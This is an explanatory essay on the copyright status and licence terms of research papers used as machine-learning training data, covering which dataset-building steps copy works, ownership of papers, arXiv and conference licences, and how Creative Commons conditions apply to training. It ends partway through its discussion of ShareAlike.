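# The legal basis for using research papers, abstracts and talk recordings as machine-learning data

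## How copyright applies when research literature becomes data

Research literature makes up a good deal of the training data from which machine-learning systems learn. Researchers and companies use published papers, abstracts and recordings of conference talks to build search tools, classifiers and language models. The Pile, a text collection used to train several language models, includes text from PubMed Central, an archive of nearly five million biomedical articles. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, lists academic papers among the sources that developers generally rate highly, because they are edited, contain many facts and cover many subjects.

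Most research papers, abstracts and talk recordings are under copyright. Copyright arises automatically when an author sets down something original in lasting form, without registration or a © notice. It is national law, but treaties have made the basic rules similar across countries. Under those rules, copying a protected work requires the rights holder's permission unless the law itself allows it. A dataset builder therefore needs to know what copyright covers in a paper and which steps in building the dataset involve copying it.

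### What copyright covers in a paper

Copyright covers the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. In the United States, section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" (official text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site). Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, makes the same distinction and lists "mathematical concepts as such" among the things copyright does not protect (text in *Copyright Works*, a commentary from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body).

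A dispute between two engineering groups at Northwestern University shows how the rule applies to research writing. A federal appeals court ruled on it in 2011, and Quilter (2015) edited the opinion for teaching as *1F Ho v. Taflove*. Professor Seng-Tiong Ho had developed a mathematical model of how electrons behave in a photonic device. One of his students moved to Professor Allen Taflove's group, and the two published a symposium paper and a journal article on the model. They gave no credit to Ho or to his student Yingyan Huang, some of whose thesis figures they used. Ho and Huang counted thirty-three copied items (55 per cent text, 30 per cent equations and 15 per cent figures) and lost on all of them.

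The court held that the model was an idea, since its whole value lay in describing nature accurately. It also denied protection to the equations and figures under the merger doctrine, which applies when an idea has only one feasible expression and protecting that expression would amount to protecting the idea. Ho and Huang had offered no evidence that other equations or figures could express the model. The court called the text "a more difficult question". It accepted that scientific prose can have copyright, and repeated an earlier remark that Einstein's articles on relativity were original works although E=mc² was not protectable. Ho and Huang lost on the text because they had failed to answer the claim that it could hardly be worded otherwise, so it would be rash to read the case as permitting the copying of research prose in general.

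If a paper reports the melting point of a new alloy, anyone may put that number in a table, because it is a fact. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Feist* (1991), on which the *Ho* court relied, that the first person to report a fact has discovered it, not created it. The paragraphs in which the authors explain their method and discuss the result are expression, so copyright covers them. If the paper also proves a theorem, another author may restate the theorem and prove it again. Copyright covers the explanation surrounding the proof, but there may be so few ways to word a bare statement of the theorem that the merger doctrine leaves that wording unprotected.

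Copyright in figures is harder to judge. The data points in a graph are facts, and a plain plot of them looks much like the figures in *Ho*. But the *Ho* court distinguished an older case, *Flick-Reedy* (1965), in which it had held that the arrangement and presentation of mathematical data could be protected by copyright, including the colouring, shading and placement of titles. A drawn illustration of a cell or an apparatus has a stronger claim than a plot. A builder who wants the images, not just the values in them, is safest assuming that copyright applies.

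Copyright protects a paper's prose but not the facts it reports. Dataset builders often want only the facts and patterns, but copyright can still affect them because software must copy the file to extract even a melting point, and the file also contains the prose.

### The rights that copying engages

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works from it (adaptations, such as a translation or an abridgement), distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly (University of Iowa, *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*). EU law has similar rights. Its reproduction right covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent" copies, in whole or in part (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Its right of communication to the public includes putting a work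 online for people to access where and when they choose. US law has no separate right of that name and covers online sharing through the distribution, performance and display rights.

To bring a claim in the United States, the owner has to show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. The person who copied then has to point to a licence or a defence.

### From download to model output

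The Copyright Office report gives the most detailed account of which steps make copies. It does not bind courts, and the Office released it as a "pre-publication" version less than a day before the government dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter. In *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, the law firm Manatt nevertheless expected the report to have some persuasive authority.

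Suppose a builder wants ten thousand papers on battery chemistry. Downloading them makes ten thousand copies, whether they come from a journal's website or a university repository. Converting the PDFs to plain text makes a second set, and moving the text to other storage makes a third. Most people who sent comments to the Office agreed that such copying engages the reproduction right or did not dispute it. Deleting the files afterwards does not undo any infringement, because it would have occurred when the copies were made.

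Cleaning the text can raise two further problems. If the builder abridges or rewrites the papers, perhaps by having another model paraphrase them, the adaptation right may also apply. If the cleaning removes authors' names, titles or copyright lines, it may violate section 1202 of the US Copyright Act, which separately prohibits removing copyright management information. The makers of The Pile, for example, removed copyright information from PubMed abstracts.

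Training copies the papers again. The developer first loads the dataset onto fast storage, and the training program then reads it into memory in batches. In the United States, the copies in memory are less certain to count, because a copy must last for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court found that software held in a computer's memory while a technician diagnosed faults was a copy, but another found that video fragments held in a buffer for 1.2 seconds were not copies. This may matter little, since the developer also makes copies on disk. In the EU, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, took the view in November 2026 that using protected works to train language models involves reproducing them. The case before him, *Like Company v Google*, concerns a Hungarian news publisher. He thought its questions about training inadmissible for lack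 of evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and he offered some of his views on these hypothetical matters as provisional.

Publishing a dataset is a separate act from building it. Whoever posts the text files distributes copies and, in EU terms, makes the papers available to the public. Some builders publish only a list of links, as the makers of the image dataset LAION-5B did. They downloaded the images and then discarded them, so anyone who wants to use the dataset has to download them again. A list of paper identifiers with a download script would work the same way. The publisher of the list would not distribute the papers, but users would still have to copy them.

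The most contested question is whether a trained model is itself a copy of the papers, because it stores weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no text as such. The Copyright Office's answer depends on whether the model has memorised passages. If a model can produce a passage nearly word for word without the user supplying it, the passage must be in the weights in some form, and there is a strong argument that copying the weights copies the passage. Otherwise copying the weights infringes nothing, even if building the dataset did. On this view, each download of a model that has memorised protected passages would repeat the infringement, and users downloaded one version of Meta's Llama 3 more than six million times in a single month.

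Two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were reproductions, both inside the model and in its answers (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted in IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law). A law firm's case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the Munich case as pending at the higher regional court, and Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

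Part of the difference is factual, since the Munich court was convinced that the particular lyrics could be extracted from the models. For research text, that suggests looking at how often a passage is repeated in the training data. Removing duplicates from a dataset may reduce memorisation, so an abstract that appears in a dozen databases is probably more likely to be memorised than the body of a little-read paper.

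The last step is the model's output. A chatbot that reports the alloy's melting point in its own words has taken only a fact, which copyright does not protect, but one that reproduces the paper's discussion section has probably made a copy, and doing so for the public may involve further rights. Many AI research assistants also fetch papers when a user asks a question and pass them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This involves new copying, separate from any in training.

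### What can justify a step

A legal basis that covers one of these steps may not cover the next. The Munich court accepted that the EU's exception for text and data mining covered assembling the training material, but refused to apply it to training the model. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Szpunar reads the exception more broadly and considers training on protected works generally permissible under it. Even so, the exception allows only reproductions, so someone who relies on it to copy and analyse ten thousand papers cannot also rely on it to post them online.

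A builder can justify using copyrighted material in three ways. First, the rights holder may have licensed it to everyone in advance, for example under a Creative Commons licence, and the builder must then follow the licence's conditions. Second, the law may provide an exception. In the United States the main one is fair use, which courts decide by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market; the EU and several other countries have specific exceptions for text and data mining. Third, the builder may buy permission from a publisher or an intermediary. This is also a licence, but the parties negotiate its terms, and it may be the only one of the three that also provides the files, in good order and unavailable to competitors. No justification is needed for material that is not under copyright, for instance because the term has expired.

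Free access on the web is not on that list, although dataset papers often imply that it is. Developers commonly describe their sources as "publicly available", but the Copyright Office points out that this is not the same as "authorized". The Pile contained both Wikipedia, much of whose text carries a Creative Commons licence, and Books3, which anyone could also download but which consisted of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing site. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open on the web implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. He was discussing the EU's special right for press publishers, which does not extend to scientific journals, but it is hard to see why a licence should be easier to infer for an author's copyright.

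Making a paper free to read does not give readers the right to reuse it. Many journals let anyone read an article but reserve every other right. The default licence of arXiv, the largest preprint server in physics and mathematics, allows arXiv to distribute a paper but gives readers no right to reuse it. Access still matters, though less, because the EU exception applies only to works that the builder can lawfully access. According to Cornelißen's (2026) summary of Szpunar's opinion in *EuGH-Gutachten*, this requirement rules out training on material from pirate sites and shadow libraries, which distribute copyrighted works without permission.

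Crediting the author does not justify copying either. Scholars tend to think that citing a work entitles them to use it. That is true of ideas, but the rule belongs to academic ethics rather than copyright law. Taflove and his co-author credited nobody and did not infringe copyright. A dataset that names the author of every paper it contains still infringes if nothing else permits the copying. Credit is legally required when a licence makes it a condition, as most Creative Commons licences do.

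A builder who complies with copyright law may still be liable in two other ways. A contract, such as a university's subscription agreement or a website's terms of use, binds those who accepted it and may forbid things that copyright allows. For example, a researcher who bulk-downloads articles to extract melting points may break the agreement even if copyright law permits the copying. Getting past a paywall, encryption or a similar lock can also be unlawful in itself, under separate rules.

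## Who owns a published paper and what its licence allows

A licence is valid only if the person who granted it had the right to do so. For a research paper, the rights holder may be an author, an employer or a publisher, and can change between the preprint's posting and the journal's publication of the final text. A builder who finds a CC BY label on a file needs to know who put it there, when, and which version of the paper it covers.

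### The first owner

Copyright normally belongs first to the author, as under section 201 of the US Copyright Act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*. Co-authors own it together. In the United States, each of them can license the article non-exclusively if they account to one another for any income, according to *Open Access and University IP Policies in the United States* (2023), a guide from Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that advises scholars on copyright. A single co-author can therefore put a valid CC BY licence on a paper there. British law requires all the co-owners to agree to a licence. arXiv tries to avoid the problem by making the submitter confirm that the co-authors consent.

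The main exception is the "work made for hire". When employees write something within the scope of their job, US law treats the employer as the author, so a technology company normally owns the papers its research staff write.

Read literally, the work-for-hire rule would give universities the copyright in their professors' articles. Some colleges do claim it, arguing that the professor used the college's offices, library, computers and money, according to the AAUP's *Statement on Copyright* (2025). The AAUP, an association of American professors, replies that an employer controls the content and purpose of a typical work for hire, and that universities do not control research in this way. Some judges and commentators recognise a "teacher exception" that leaves such writing with the teacher, but courts have rarely had occasion to settle its scope. *Copyright and the University* (Moffat, 2025)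 finds few reported cases from higher education. Authors Alliance's *New Whitepaper* (2025) answers "maybe" to whether universities hold the rights they would need to license faculty articles to federal funders. The library coalition SPARC (2025), which co-published the white paper, advises universities to write policies that would work under any of three possible rulings.

This uncertainty about ownership should matter less to a dataset builder than to a university lawyer. Moffat reports that nearly all universities treat faculty as the owners of their papers and that faculty act as if they are. A university that had let its professors sign publishing agreements for decades would probably struggle to persuade a court that a CC BY label on one of their papers was void.

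Nobody owns US copyright in a paper that a federal employee writes as part of official duties. Section 105 of the Act denies protection to any such work, so a builder in the United States can copy a paper by staff scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) without a licence. The rule is very unusual. Authors Alliance's *The World's Most Prolific Public Domain Publisher (Sec. 105)* (2026) found no other country that gives up copyright in its government's works in this way, and every US state claims copyright in at least some of its own. It also has limits that are easy to miss:

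- It applies only in the United States. The House committee report of 1976, which govinfo prints beneath the section, leaves the government free to claim copyright in other countries.
- It does not reach research that the government merely funds. A university scientist with an NIH grant produces an ordinary copyrighted paper. Harbeson, in *Open Access and U.S. Federal Information Policy*, describes the "Federal Purpose License", under which grant recipients give the funding agency a non-exclusive licence. That may let the agency put the paper online, but it gives readers no licence to reuse it.
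- Since 2019 civilian faculty at military academies and similar institutions, now fourteen of them, have owned the copyright in what they write for scholarly journals and presses.

Different rules apply to different parts of a paper that an NIH scientist writes with four university colleagues. The colleagues have copyright in their contributions, but readers usually can't tell from the printed page who wrote which paragraph, so a builder should assume that the whole paper needs a legal basis.

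### How publishers acquire rights

US law requires a signed document to transfer copyright, in whole or in part. If a conference prints a paper without one, the law presumes that the organisers acquired only the privilege of publishing it in that collection, in revisions of the collection and in later volumes of the same series, and that the authors kept all other rights. Papers in old workshop proceedings may therefore still belong to their authors if the organisers never collected signed forms, regardless of the volume's copyright notice.

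Publishers commonly use copyright transfers and exclusive licences to publish. Under a copyright transfer, the publisher becomes the owner, and a model builder who wants permission has to ask the publisher because the author has no rights left to license. Under an exclusive licence, the author formally remains the owner, and the article may read "© The Authors". But the publisher alone controls the rights licensed to it, and US law treats the agreement as a transfer of those rights, so the copyright line doesn't reliably show whom to ask for permission.

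An open-access agreement usually puts a Creative Commons licence on the article, which gives the public permission directly. In a report on AI, the University of California Academic Senate counts authors' ability to keep their copyright, instead of transferring it to commercial publishers, as an advantage of open access. If the licence bars commercial use, a company still has to find out who holds the commercial rights, because some publishers take those from the author under a separate exclusive licence.

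Authors can terminate a US copyright transfer or licence made since 1978 during a five-year window, which generally opens 35 years after the grant. If several co-authors signed, a majority of them must agree. For a transfer signed in 1990, the window opened around 2025. The right covers non-exclusive licences and overrides any agreement to the contrary, so even an "irrevocable" Creative Commons licence from 2013 might be open to termination from 2048. It does not apply to works made for hire, and few scholars are likely to use it.

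### Preprint, accepted manuscript and version of record

A single paper often exists in three versions, each with its own terms. The preprint is the text before peer review, the accepted manuscript is the author's file after review, and the version of record is the article as the journal publishes it. A team that writes a paper on a new alloy might post the preprint on arXiv under the default licence, deposit the accepted manuscript a year later under CC BY-NC-ND because the journal allows nothing freer, and leave the version of record behind a paywall. All three files report the same results and share much of their wording, but a licence on one gives no permission for the others.

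The terms can also differ between versions of one arXiv paper, because the submitter chooses a licence for each version and cannot revoke it. If version 1 carries the default licence and version 2 carries CC BY, a builder who downloads version 1 cannot rely on version 2's licence. *Governing Knowledge Reuse through Research Infrastructure* (Wang and Zhang) found that arXiv's public metadata hold only one licence per paper, so the licence page for each version is the safer record.

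A builder can tell little about a paper's licence from where the file is hosted. PubMed Central, for example, offers its articles in bulk under either the licence statement on each article or the funder's policy, so a builder has to check each article's terms.

### arXiv's six options

Anyone who submits to arXiv chooses one of five licences or CC0, the public-domain dedication. Wang and Zhang, economists at the University of Delaware, measured how often submitters chose each option.

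| Option | What readers may do | Share in 2019 | Share in the 90 days from 9 November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Copy, adapt and use commercially, with credit | 3.4% | 36.2%, counted together with CC BY-SA |
| CC BY-SA | The same, but adaptations must carry the same licence | 0.7% | Included in the figure for CC BY |
| CC BY-NC-SA | Copy and adapt for non-commercial purposes, with credit and under the same licence | 2.1% | 3.4% |
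| CC BY-NC-ND | Share unaltered copies for non-commercial purposes, with credit | Not offered | 6.4% |
| CC0 | Anything, without conditions | 0.9% | About 2% |
| arXiv default licence | Read and download the paper from arXiv | 92.1% | 52.0% |

CC0 is rare partly because many journals require authors to transfer copyright, and an author who has given it up has none to transfer. arXiv added CC BY-NC-ND in November 2020 for authors whose papers journals had already accepted, so that they could let others share the work while complying with the journals' policies, according to an announcement reproduced by the French research-information site LaLIST (2020). What the Creative Commons conditions require of someone who trains a model is a separate and harder question.

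arXiv's default licence consists of four statements, reprinted in *Structured Knowledge Discovery from Massive Text Corpus* (2019). The submitter gives arXiv a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to distribute the article, certifies the right to do so, accepts that arXiv cannot completely remove a paper, and accepts that arXiv may reclassify or reject it. None of these statements grants rights to readers. Exceptions such as fair use still apply, so *Open Science in Software Engineering* (2019) overstates the position when it concludes that, in theory, readers may only read such a paper, but it is right about the licence itself. Papers from 1991 to 2003 carry an "assumed" licence that works in the same way.

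arXiv's help page *Reuse Requests* puts the "overwhelming majority" of papers under the default licence. That was plainly true until November 2020, when arXiv reordered its licence menu. The default licence had stood first among the main licences and moved to the end, while CC BY moved to the top. Wang and Zhang compared papers from just before and just after the change and estimate that it raised the use of CC BY and CC BY-SA by 28 percentage points. The increase in computer science was about the same. Across 2019 to 2022, 68 per cent of the papers in their sample had the default licence, which implies that roughly half of those posted after the change did.

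These figures stop at 2022 and cover only papers with a single version, because a later revision can overwrite the licence in the metadata. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a dataset that admitted only openly licensed papers, and about 15 per cent of all arXiv papers qualified. Old papers lower that share considerably. It is probably much larger among recent machine-learning papers, while almost no physics papers from the 1990s are openly licensed.

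Some arXiv papers are openly licensed even though their metadata shows the default licence. arXiv tells authors who want a licence that is not on its menu to select the default and state the licence they want on the first page of the paper. A filter that reads only the metadata will miss these papers.

### What arXiv's bulk download permits

arXiv offers the whole collection for download, as PDFs and as source files, through Amazon's cloud storage, where the downloader pays for the bandwidth. In March 2023 the files came to about 5.6 terabytes. Commercial projects need not sign an agreement first, according to arXiv's *Bulk Access Overview*, though the licences of the individual papers still apply. AI companies use this route. In May 2026 a member of Anthropic's pretraining data team wrote to arXiv's technical forum on Google Groups that the team takes arXiv source files from the cloud storage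 and that the files for some 247,000 papers were out of date.

Downloading the files gives the builder no new rights in them. arXiv does not own the papers, and under the default licence it cannot pass on the right to distribute them. It asks anyone who builds an index or tool on the full text to send users back to arXiv for the papers. When Ratnaparkhi (2020) asked about adding arXiv's content to a library portal, Jim Entwood of arXiv replied that most articles carry the minimal licence and "may not be redistributed".

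The agreement surrounding arXiv's default licence arguably permits private analysis. Authors who submit under arXiv's current terms allow users to access and view the work and to make other uses consistent with arXiv's services and objectives, and arXiv has long held that open access should allow computation on collections of articles. On that reading, authors have agreed to some kind of text mining. But arXiv tells people who want to reuse a paper under the default licence to contact the author, and training a commercial chatbot is hard to describe as one of arXiv's objectives. The clause also doesn't cover papers submitted under earlier terms that lacked it. It is at best a supporting argument for a builder who also relies on an exception. Downloading papers from arXiv gives the builder firmer legal support wherever an exception requires lawful access, because the authors have authorised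 arXiv to distribute them.

Builders have to match the files to their licences themselves. Colin (2021), in *Bulk data access for licenses?*, complained that retrieving every paper's licence through arXiv's metadata service would take a very long time. Public snapshots of the metadata now include each paper's licence, and Wang and Zhang used a snapshot with nearly three million records.

### Conference proceedings

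Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, whose terms vary by venue and year. According to *Structured Knowledge Discovery from Massive Text Corpus*, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) licenses its older papers under CC BY-NC-SA and those from 2016 onwards under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use. The licence can therefore allow a company to train on a 2016 paper but not on one from 2015. These terms cover only ACL's own materials, and its archive, the ACL Anthology, also hosts other organisations' proceedings.

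By 2025, other venues had broadly settled into two groups. In the first, authors keep their copyright. PMLR, which publishes the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), used CC BY, as did ICLR, whose papers appear on the reviewing site OpenReview with a licence on each paper's page. NeurIPS also left copyright with its authors and showed a licence on OpenReview for its recent papers. Its older proceedings are free to read but often carry no public licence, so a builder cannot apply the recent terms to them.

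The second group works like traditional publishing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) took a transfer of copyright and reserved all rights. For papers from the large computer-vision conferences, the Computer Vision Foundation (CVF) posts the accepted version for free, while the engineering society IEEE takes a transfer of copyright and sells the version of record. Under the notice on the CVF site, copyright stays with the authors or other holders and readers get no general right to reuse the papers, although they are among the easiest in the field to download.

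ACM, the Association for Computing Machinery, has been moving from the second group to the first. It planned to make all its publications open access from January 2026, with Creative Commons licences on new papers. The move does not by itself relicense older papers, which were published under a copyright transfer, an exclusive licence or an open-access agreement. Because these venues sometimes revise their forms, the notice on a paper is better evidence of its terms than the name of the conference.

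### A borrowed figure in a CC BY paper

Suppose the alloy paper appears under CC BY and includes a phase diagram from a 1998 journal article, captioned "reproduced with permission from the publisher". The publisher allowed the authors to print the diagram, but not to license it to others. A Creative Commons licence covers only the rights that the licensor has authority to license, so the CC BY label covers the authors' text and their own figures but not the diagram. The licence also comes without any warranty, so a builder who trusted the label has no claim under the licence against the authors.

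An image without a credit line may still belong to someone else. The authors may have included it under an exception such as fair use, which covers only their own use, or they may have simply copied it. Submitters must promise arXiv that they have the right to include any third-party material, but that promise does not bind the material's owner. Builders of a text dataset can easily leave figures out, since arXiv's source files usually store them separately. Builders of a scientific image dataset need to search the captions for phrases such as "adapted from" and "courtesy of", though this will miss some third-party images.

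### A CC BY preprint and a later transfer

If a team posts a preprint under CC BY in March and signs the copyright over to a journal in September, the journal owns the copyright, but the earlier licence should survive. CC BY 4.0 makes the grant "irrevocable". Under section 205(e) of the US Copyright Act, a non-exclusive licence prevails over a conflicting transfer if the owner granted it in a signed document and the licensee took it before the transfer. German law has a similar rule.

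A publisher could still object that arXiv's authors click through a form and sign nothing by hand. This objection is weak, because in *Metropolitan Regional Information Systems v. American Home Realty Network* (2013) a federal appeals court accepted a click as a signature even for a full transfer of copyright. The stronger objection is that a builder who downloads the preprint in December arguably takes the licence after the transfer. The statute also protects a licensee who acts in good faith before the publisher has recorded the transfer with the Copyright Office, but only if the licensee has no notice of the transfer, and the journal's own copyright line might count as notice.

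The builder's answer is that the authors licensed the preprint to everyone in March, so in September they could transfer to the journal only the rights they still had. That seems right, because otherwise a private contract could end a public licence for every future reader. The authors may have broken a promise to the journal, but that dispute is between them and the journal. For this reason, *Open Science in Software Engineering* advises authors who are certain to publish with a traditional publisher to choose arXiv's default licence. The public licence covers only the preprint, and the journal's edited and typeset version remains under the journal's terms.

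Authors who transfer their copyright and then post the accepted manuscript under CC BY without the journal's consent are licensing something they no longer own, so the CC BY label gives the builder no protection.

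## Creative Commons conditions applied to training data

The conditions of a Creative Commons licence apply only to copying that needs permission. If a company trains a commercial model on CC BY-NC papers in a country where an exception allows that copying, it has not broken the licence, because it never relied on it. Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the licences, takes this view. It explained its reasoning to AI developers in May 2025 and kept the same position when it reviewed its advice in September 2026.

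### How an exception removes the conditions

The argument has four premises:

1. A Creative Commons licence is a permission under copyright, and its conditions are limits on that permission.
2. Copying needs permission only if copyright covers it and no exception allows it.
3. The licence yields to exceptions. Under section 2(a)(2) of the current version, 4.0, people whose use falls within an exception need not comply with the terms.
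4. In some countries an exception covers some or all of the copying involved in training.

It follows that in those countries, and for that copying, BY, NC, ND and SA have no legal force.

Under section 2(a)(2), the conditions of a Creative Commons licence, such as giving credit or avoiding commercial use, do not apply where a copyright exception covers the use, although some other contracts do impose such conditions regardless. It is much less certain whether an exception covers training. Creative Commons finds no consensus on whether training even exercises one of the owner's exclusive rights. In *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, Hollich (2026) lists recent rulings, including one American decision that training was fair use and another that it was not.

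European authors can reserve their rights against the EU's general exception for text and data mining. A commercial developer then needs permission, so the licence's conditions apply again, as Szkalej and Senftleben (2024) explain in *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning*, a University of Amsterdam report. Authors cannot opt out of the separate exception for research organisations.

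Authors who chose CC BY-NC to keep companies from profiting from their work may feel cheated when a copyright exception allows AI training on it anyway. Kochetkov (2025), in *Who Owns the Knowledge?*, argues that Creative Commons licences fail to deal with AI training and that authors should be able to refuse it regardless of fair use. But an exception that overrides CC BY-NC also overrides "all rights reserved", so a stricter licence would not have helped these authors, and his complaint is about the exception rather than the licences.

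Authors who publish openly, however, give up one way to keep their work out of training data. A paywall can deny a developer the lawful access that the EU exceptions require, while a free copy provides it. Anna Tumadóttir, the chief executive of Creative Commons, acknowledges in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) that exceptions leave people who share openly with few ways to set conditions, and that some restrict access instead. Similar concerns arose in 2019, when it emerged that IBM had built a facial recognition dataset largely from Creative Commons-licensed photographs on Flickr. Creative Commons replied that copyright was a poor tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance.

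Creative Commons advises authors to pick the most flexible licence that suits their aims. Its *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025) calls a stricter licence "not an effective approach" to preventing training, and its *CC License Guidance* says that only keeping a work private guarantees that no AI system will use it. In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), Creative Commons regrets that ACM now recommends CC BY-NC-ND as a means of control. Stricter terms mostly restrict people, since a teacher needs permission to publish a translation of a paper under that licence even if a court has ruled that a company's training on it is fair use.

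The NC condition matters more than this advice suggests. If a company loses on fair use, or trains in Europe on a paper whose author has reserved rights, a CC BY licence would still permit the training. A CC BY-NC licence would not permit commercial training, so the author would have a claim. The choice of licence therefore matters when no exception covers the training, and nobody can yet predict how often that will happen.

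### Which conditions apply before anything is published

According to Creative Commons, where copying needs permission, the BY, SA and ND conditions apply only when someone shares the work or an adaptation of it with the public, while NC applies to every use that needs permission.

| Condition | Copying and training in private | Publishing the papers as a dataset |
|---|---|---|
| BY | No duty | Credit each paper, link its licence and note any changes |
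| SA | No duty | As for BY, and license adapted versions on the same terms |
| ND | No duty under version 4.0 | Share only unadapted text, with credit |
| NC | Non-commercial purposes only | Non-commercial purposes only, with credit |

A company that trains on ten thousand CC BY papers and releases neither the files nor a model that has memorised passages from them therefore owes nobody credit under the licence. Creative Commons also gives developers stricter instructions for following the licences even where the law may not require it, and warns that anyone who adopts them will probably do more than they have to. People sometimes quote these instructions as if they were the legal analysis.

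### BY: credit for millions of papers

Anyone who shares a CC BY 4.0 paper must keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the reference to the licence if the author supplied them, and must say whether the text has changed. They can do this in any way that is reasonable for the medium, including a link to a page with the required information, so the details need not appear beside each paragraph.

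For a dataset of a million papers, the attribution condition suggests keeping one record per paper with the title, the authors, a link to the source, the licence and a note of any changes, such as "text extracted from PDF". Builders can generate these records automatically, so the dataset's size is a weak reason to omit them. The usual mistake is to remove author lines during cleaning and then publish the text with a single credit to arXiv, which hosts the papers but did not write them. A builder who fails to give credit loses permission automatically, though version 4.0 of the licences restores it if the builder fixes the fault within 30 days of discovering it.

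Creative Commons cautiously advises that, for a trained model, a link to the source of the dataset could be enough attribution. If the model contains no protected text, releasing it does not share the papers, so the link is optional. If the model reproduces a paragraph from a CC BY paper, the developer has shared part of that paper, and a link to a collection of millions does little to credit its author. The developer usually cannot tell when this happens. Creative Commons has wavered on whether anyone is to blame. In May 2026 it blamed missing credit on developers' design choices. By November, Harris (2026) wrote in *Advancing CC Signals* that it generally isn't possible to trace a particular response to a particular training source.

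Assistants that fetch papers while answering a question can identify their sources, because the software can track which files it opened. Even so, a study by the AI Disclosures Project, cited by Creative Commons, found that more than 30 per cent of responses from leading models with web search gave no attribution. An assistant that shows readers a passage from a CC BY paper without credit breaches the licence, unless an exception such as the right to quote covers the passage.

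### NC: the use, not the user

In version 4.0, "NonCommercial" means "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The definition concerns what someone does with the work, so a company can make a non-commercial use and a charity can make a commercial one. In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), an American appeals court held that school districts could pay FedEx to photocopy maths materials licensed under CC BY-NC-SA. FedEx profited from the copying, but the schools' own use was non-commercial. By the same reasoning, a university that trains a model for research may rent servers from a commercial cloud provider.

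According to Creative Commons' *Content mining*, anyone who mines papers primarily for commercial purposes must leave out material under the three licences with an NC condition. Everyone else may mine material under all six licences. What counts as "primarily" commercial is open to argument.

A company's research laboratory that trains a model on CC BY-NC papers in order to publish a scientific article may or may not meet the non-commercial condition. The article is free for anyone to read, but companies fund research because they expect to gain from it, and "commercial advantage" covers more than sales. The use probably meets the condition if the study compares two ways of training and the company then sets the models aside, but probably not if the article announces the company's next commercial model. A plan written before the training began would be better evidence of purpose than an explanation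 offered afterwards.

The company might later sell the laboratory's model. Creative Commons advises developers who want to follow NC strictly to keep every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model, free of commercial gain. This advice may be stricter than the law. Selling weights that contain no protected text needs no permission, so it is hard to see how the NC condition could apply to the sale. However, a court could take a quick move from laboratory to product as a sign that the training had been commercial from the start.

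A university that sells access to a model trained on the same papers is in a weaker position. If it trained the model to sell subscriptions, it copied the papers for monetary compensation, and being a nonprofit doesn't change that. A fee that only covers the cost of the servers is easier to defend. If the model answers questions by retrieving the CC BY-NC papers and showing passages from them, it copies protected text for each paying customer, and the university cannot justify that copying by having trained the model for research.

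Giving the weights away avoids the payment, but others can still use them commercially. Publicly funded projects in Europe have met a similar problem with the mining exceptions. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) reports that these projects have to release their weights openly, including for commercial use, so their developers routinely rely on the general exception, even though they then have to check for authors' opt-outs. The NC definition looks less demanding because it depends on the university's own purpose, and a free release is not aimed at payment.

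### ND: extracted text and private adaptations

Version 4.0 of the ND licenses lets people share a work in whole or in part, and make adaptations as long as they do not share them. A builder may therefore translate an ND paper into English and train on the translation, provided the translation stays private. Under CC BY-NC-ND the purpose must also be non-commercial. Many readers wrongly assume that ND forbids training. For example, the University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* advises authors that ND prevents any reuse except reproducing the entire work, and so "would seem to prevent use in LLM training".

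A dataset builder must not publish adaptations of works under a NoDerivatives licence. Version 4.0 lets anyone make the technical changes needed to put a work into another format, and these changes never count as adaptation. Plain text extracted from a PDF should therefore be safe to share, and so should text without its figures, since the licence covers parts of a work. Summaries, simplified versions and translations are adaptations. Labels marking chemical names are safer in a separate file that refers to positions in the text.

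The older version 3.0 NoDerivatives (ND) licences give no right to make adaptations, beyond technical changes of format. Developers who use a model to paraphrase papers for training, a common way to make synthetic data, would need permission for each ND 3.0 paper even if they never published the paraphrases.

Creative Commons' cautious advice is to leave ND papers out of training data. This makes some sense for a developer who intends to release the model, because nobody can guarantee that the weights contain no altered passage.

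### SA: whether a dataset or a model is an adaptation

The ShareAlike (SA) condition applies to "adapted material", which in version 4.0 means material based on the licensed work and changed in a way that requires the author's permission. Szkalej and Senftleben infer from this definition that adapted material must still contain protected traces of the original. Under this test, a trained model that has memorised no passages is not adapted material, so a company can train on CC BY-SA papers and keep its model closed.

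Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) describes memorisation as "generally uncommon", but under the Munich court's reasoning in the song-lyrics case, a released model could contain parts of a CC BY-SA paper.

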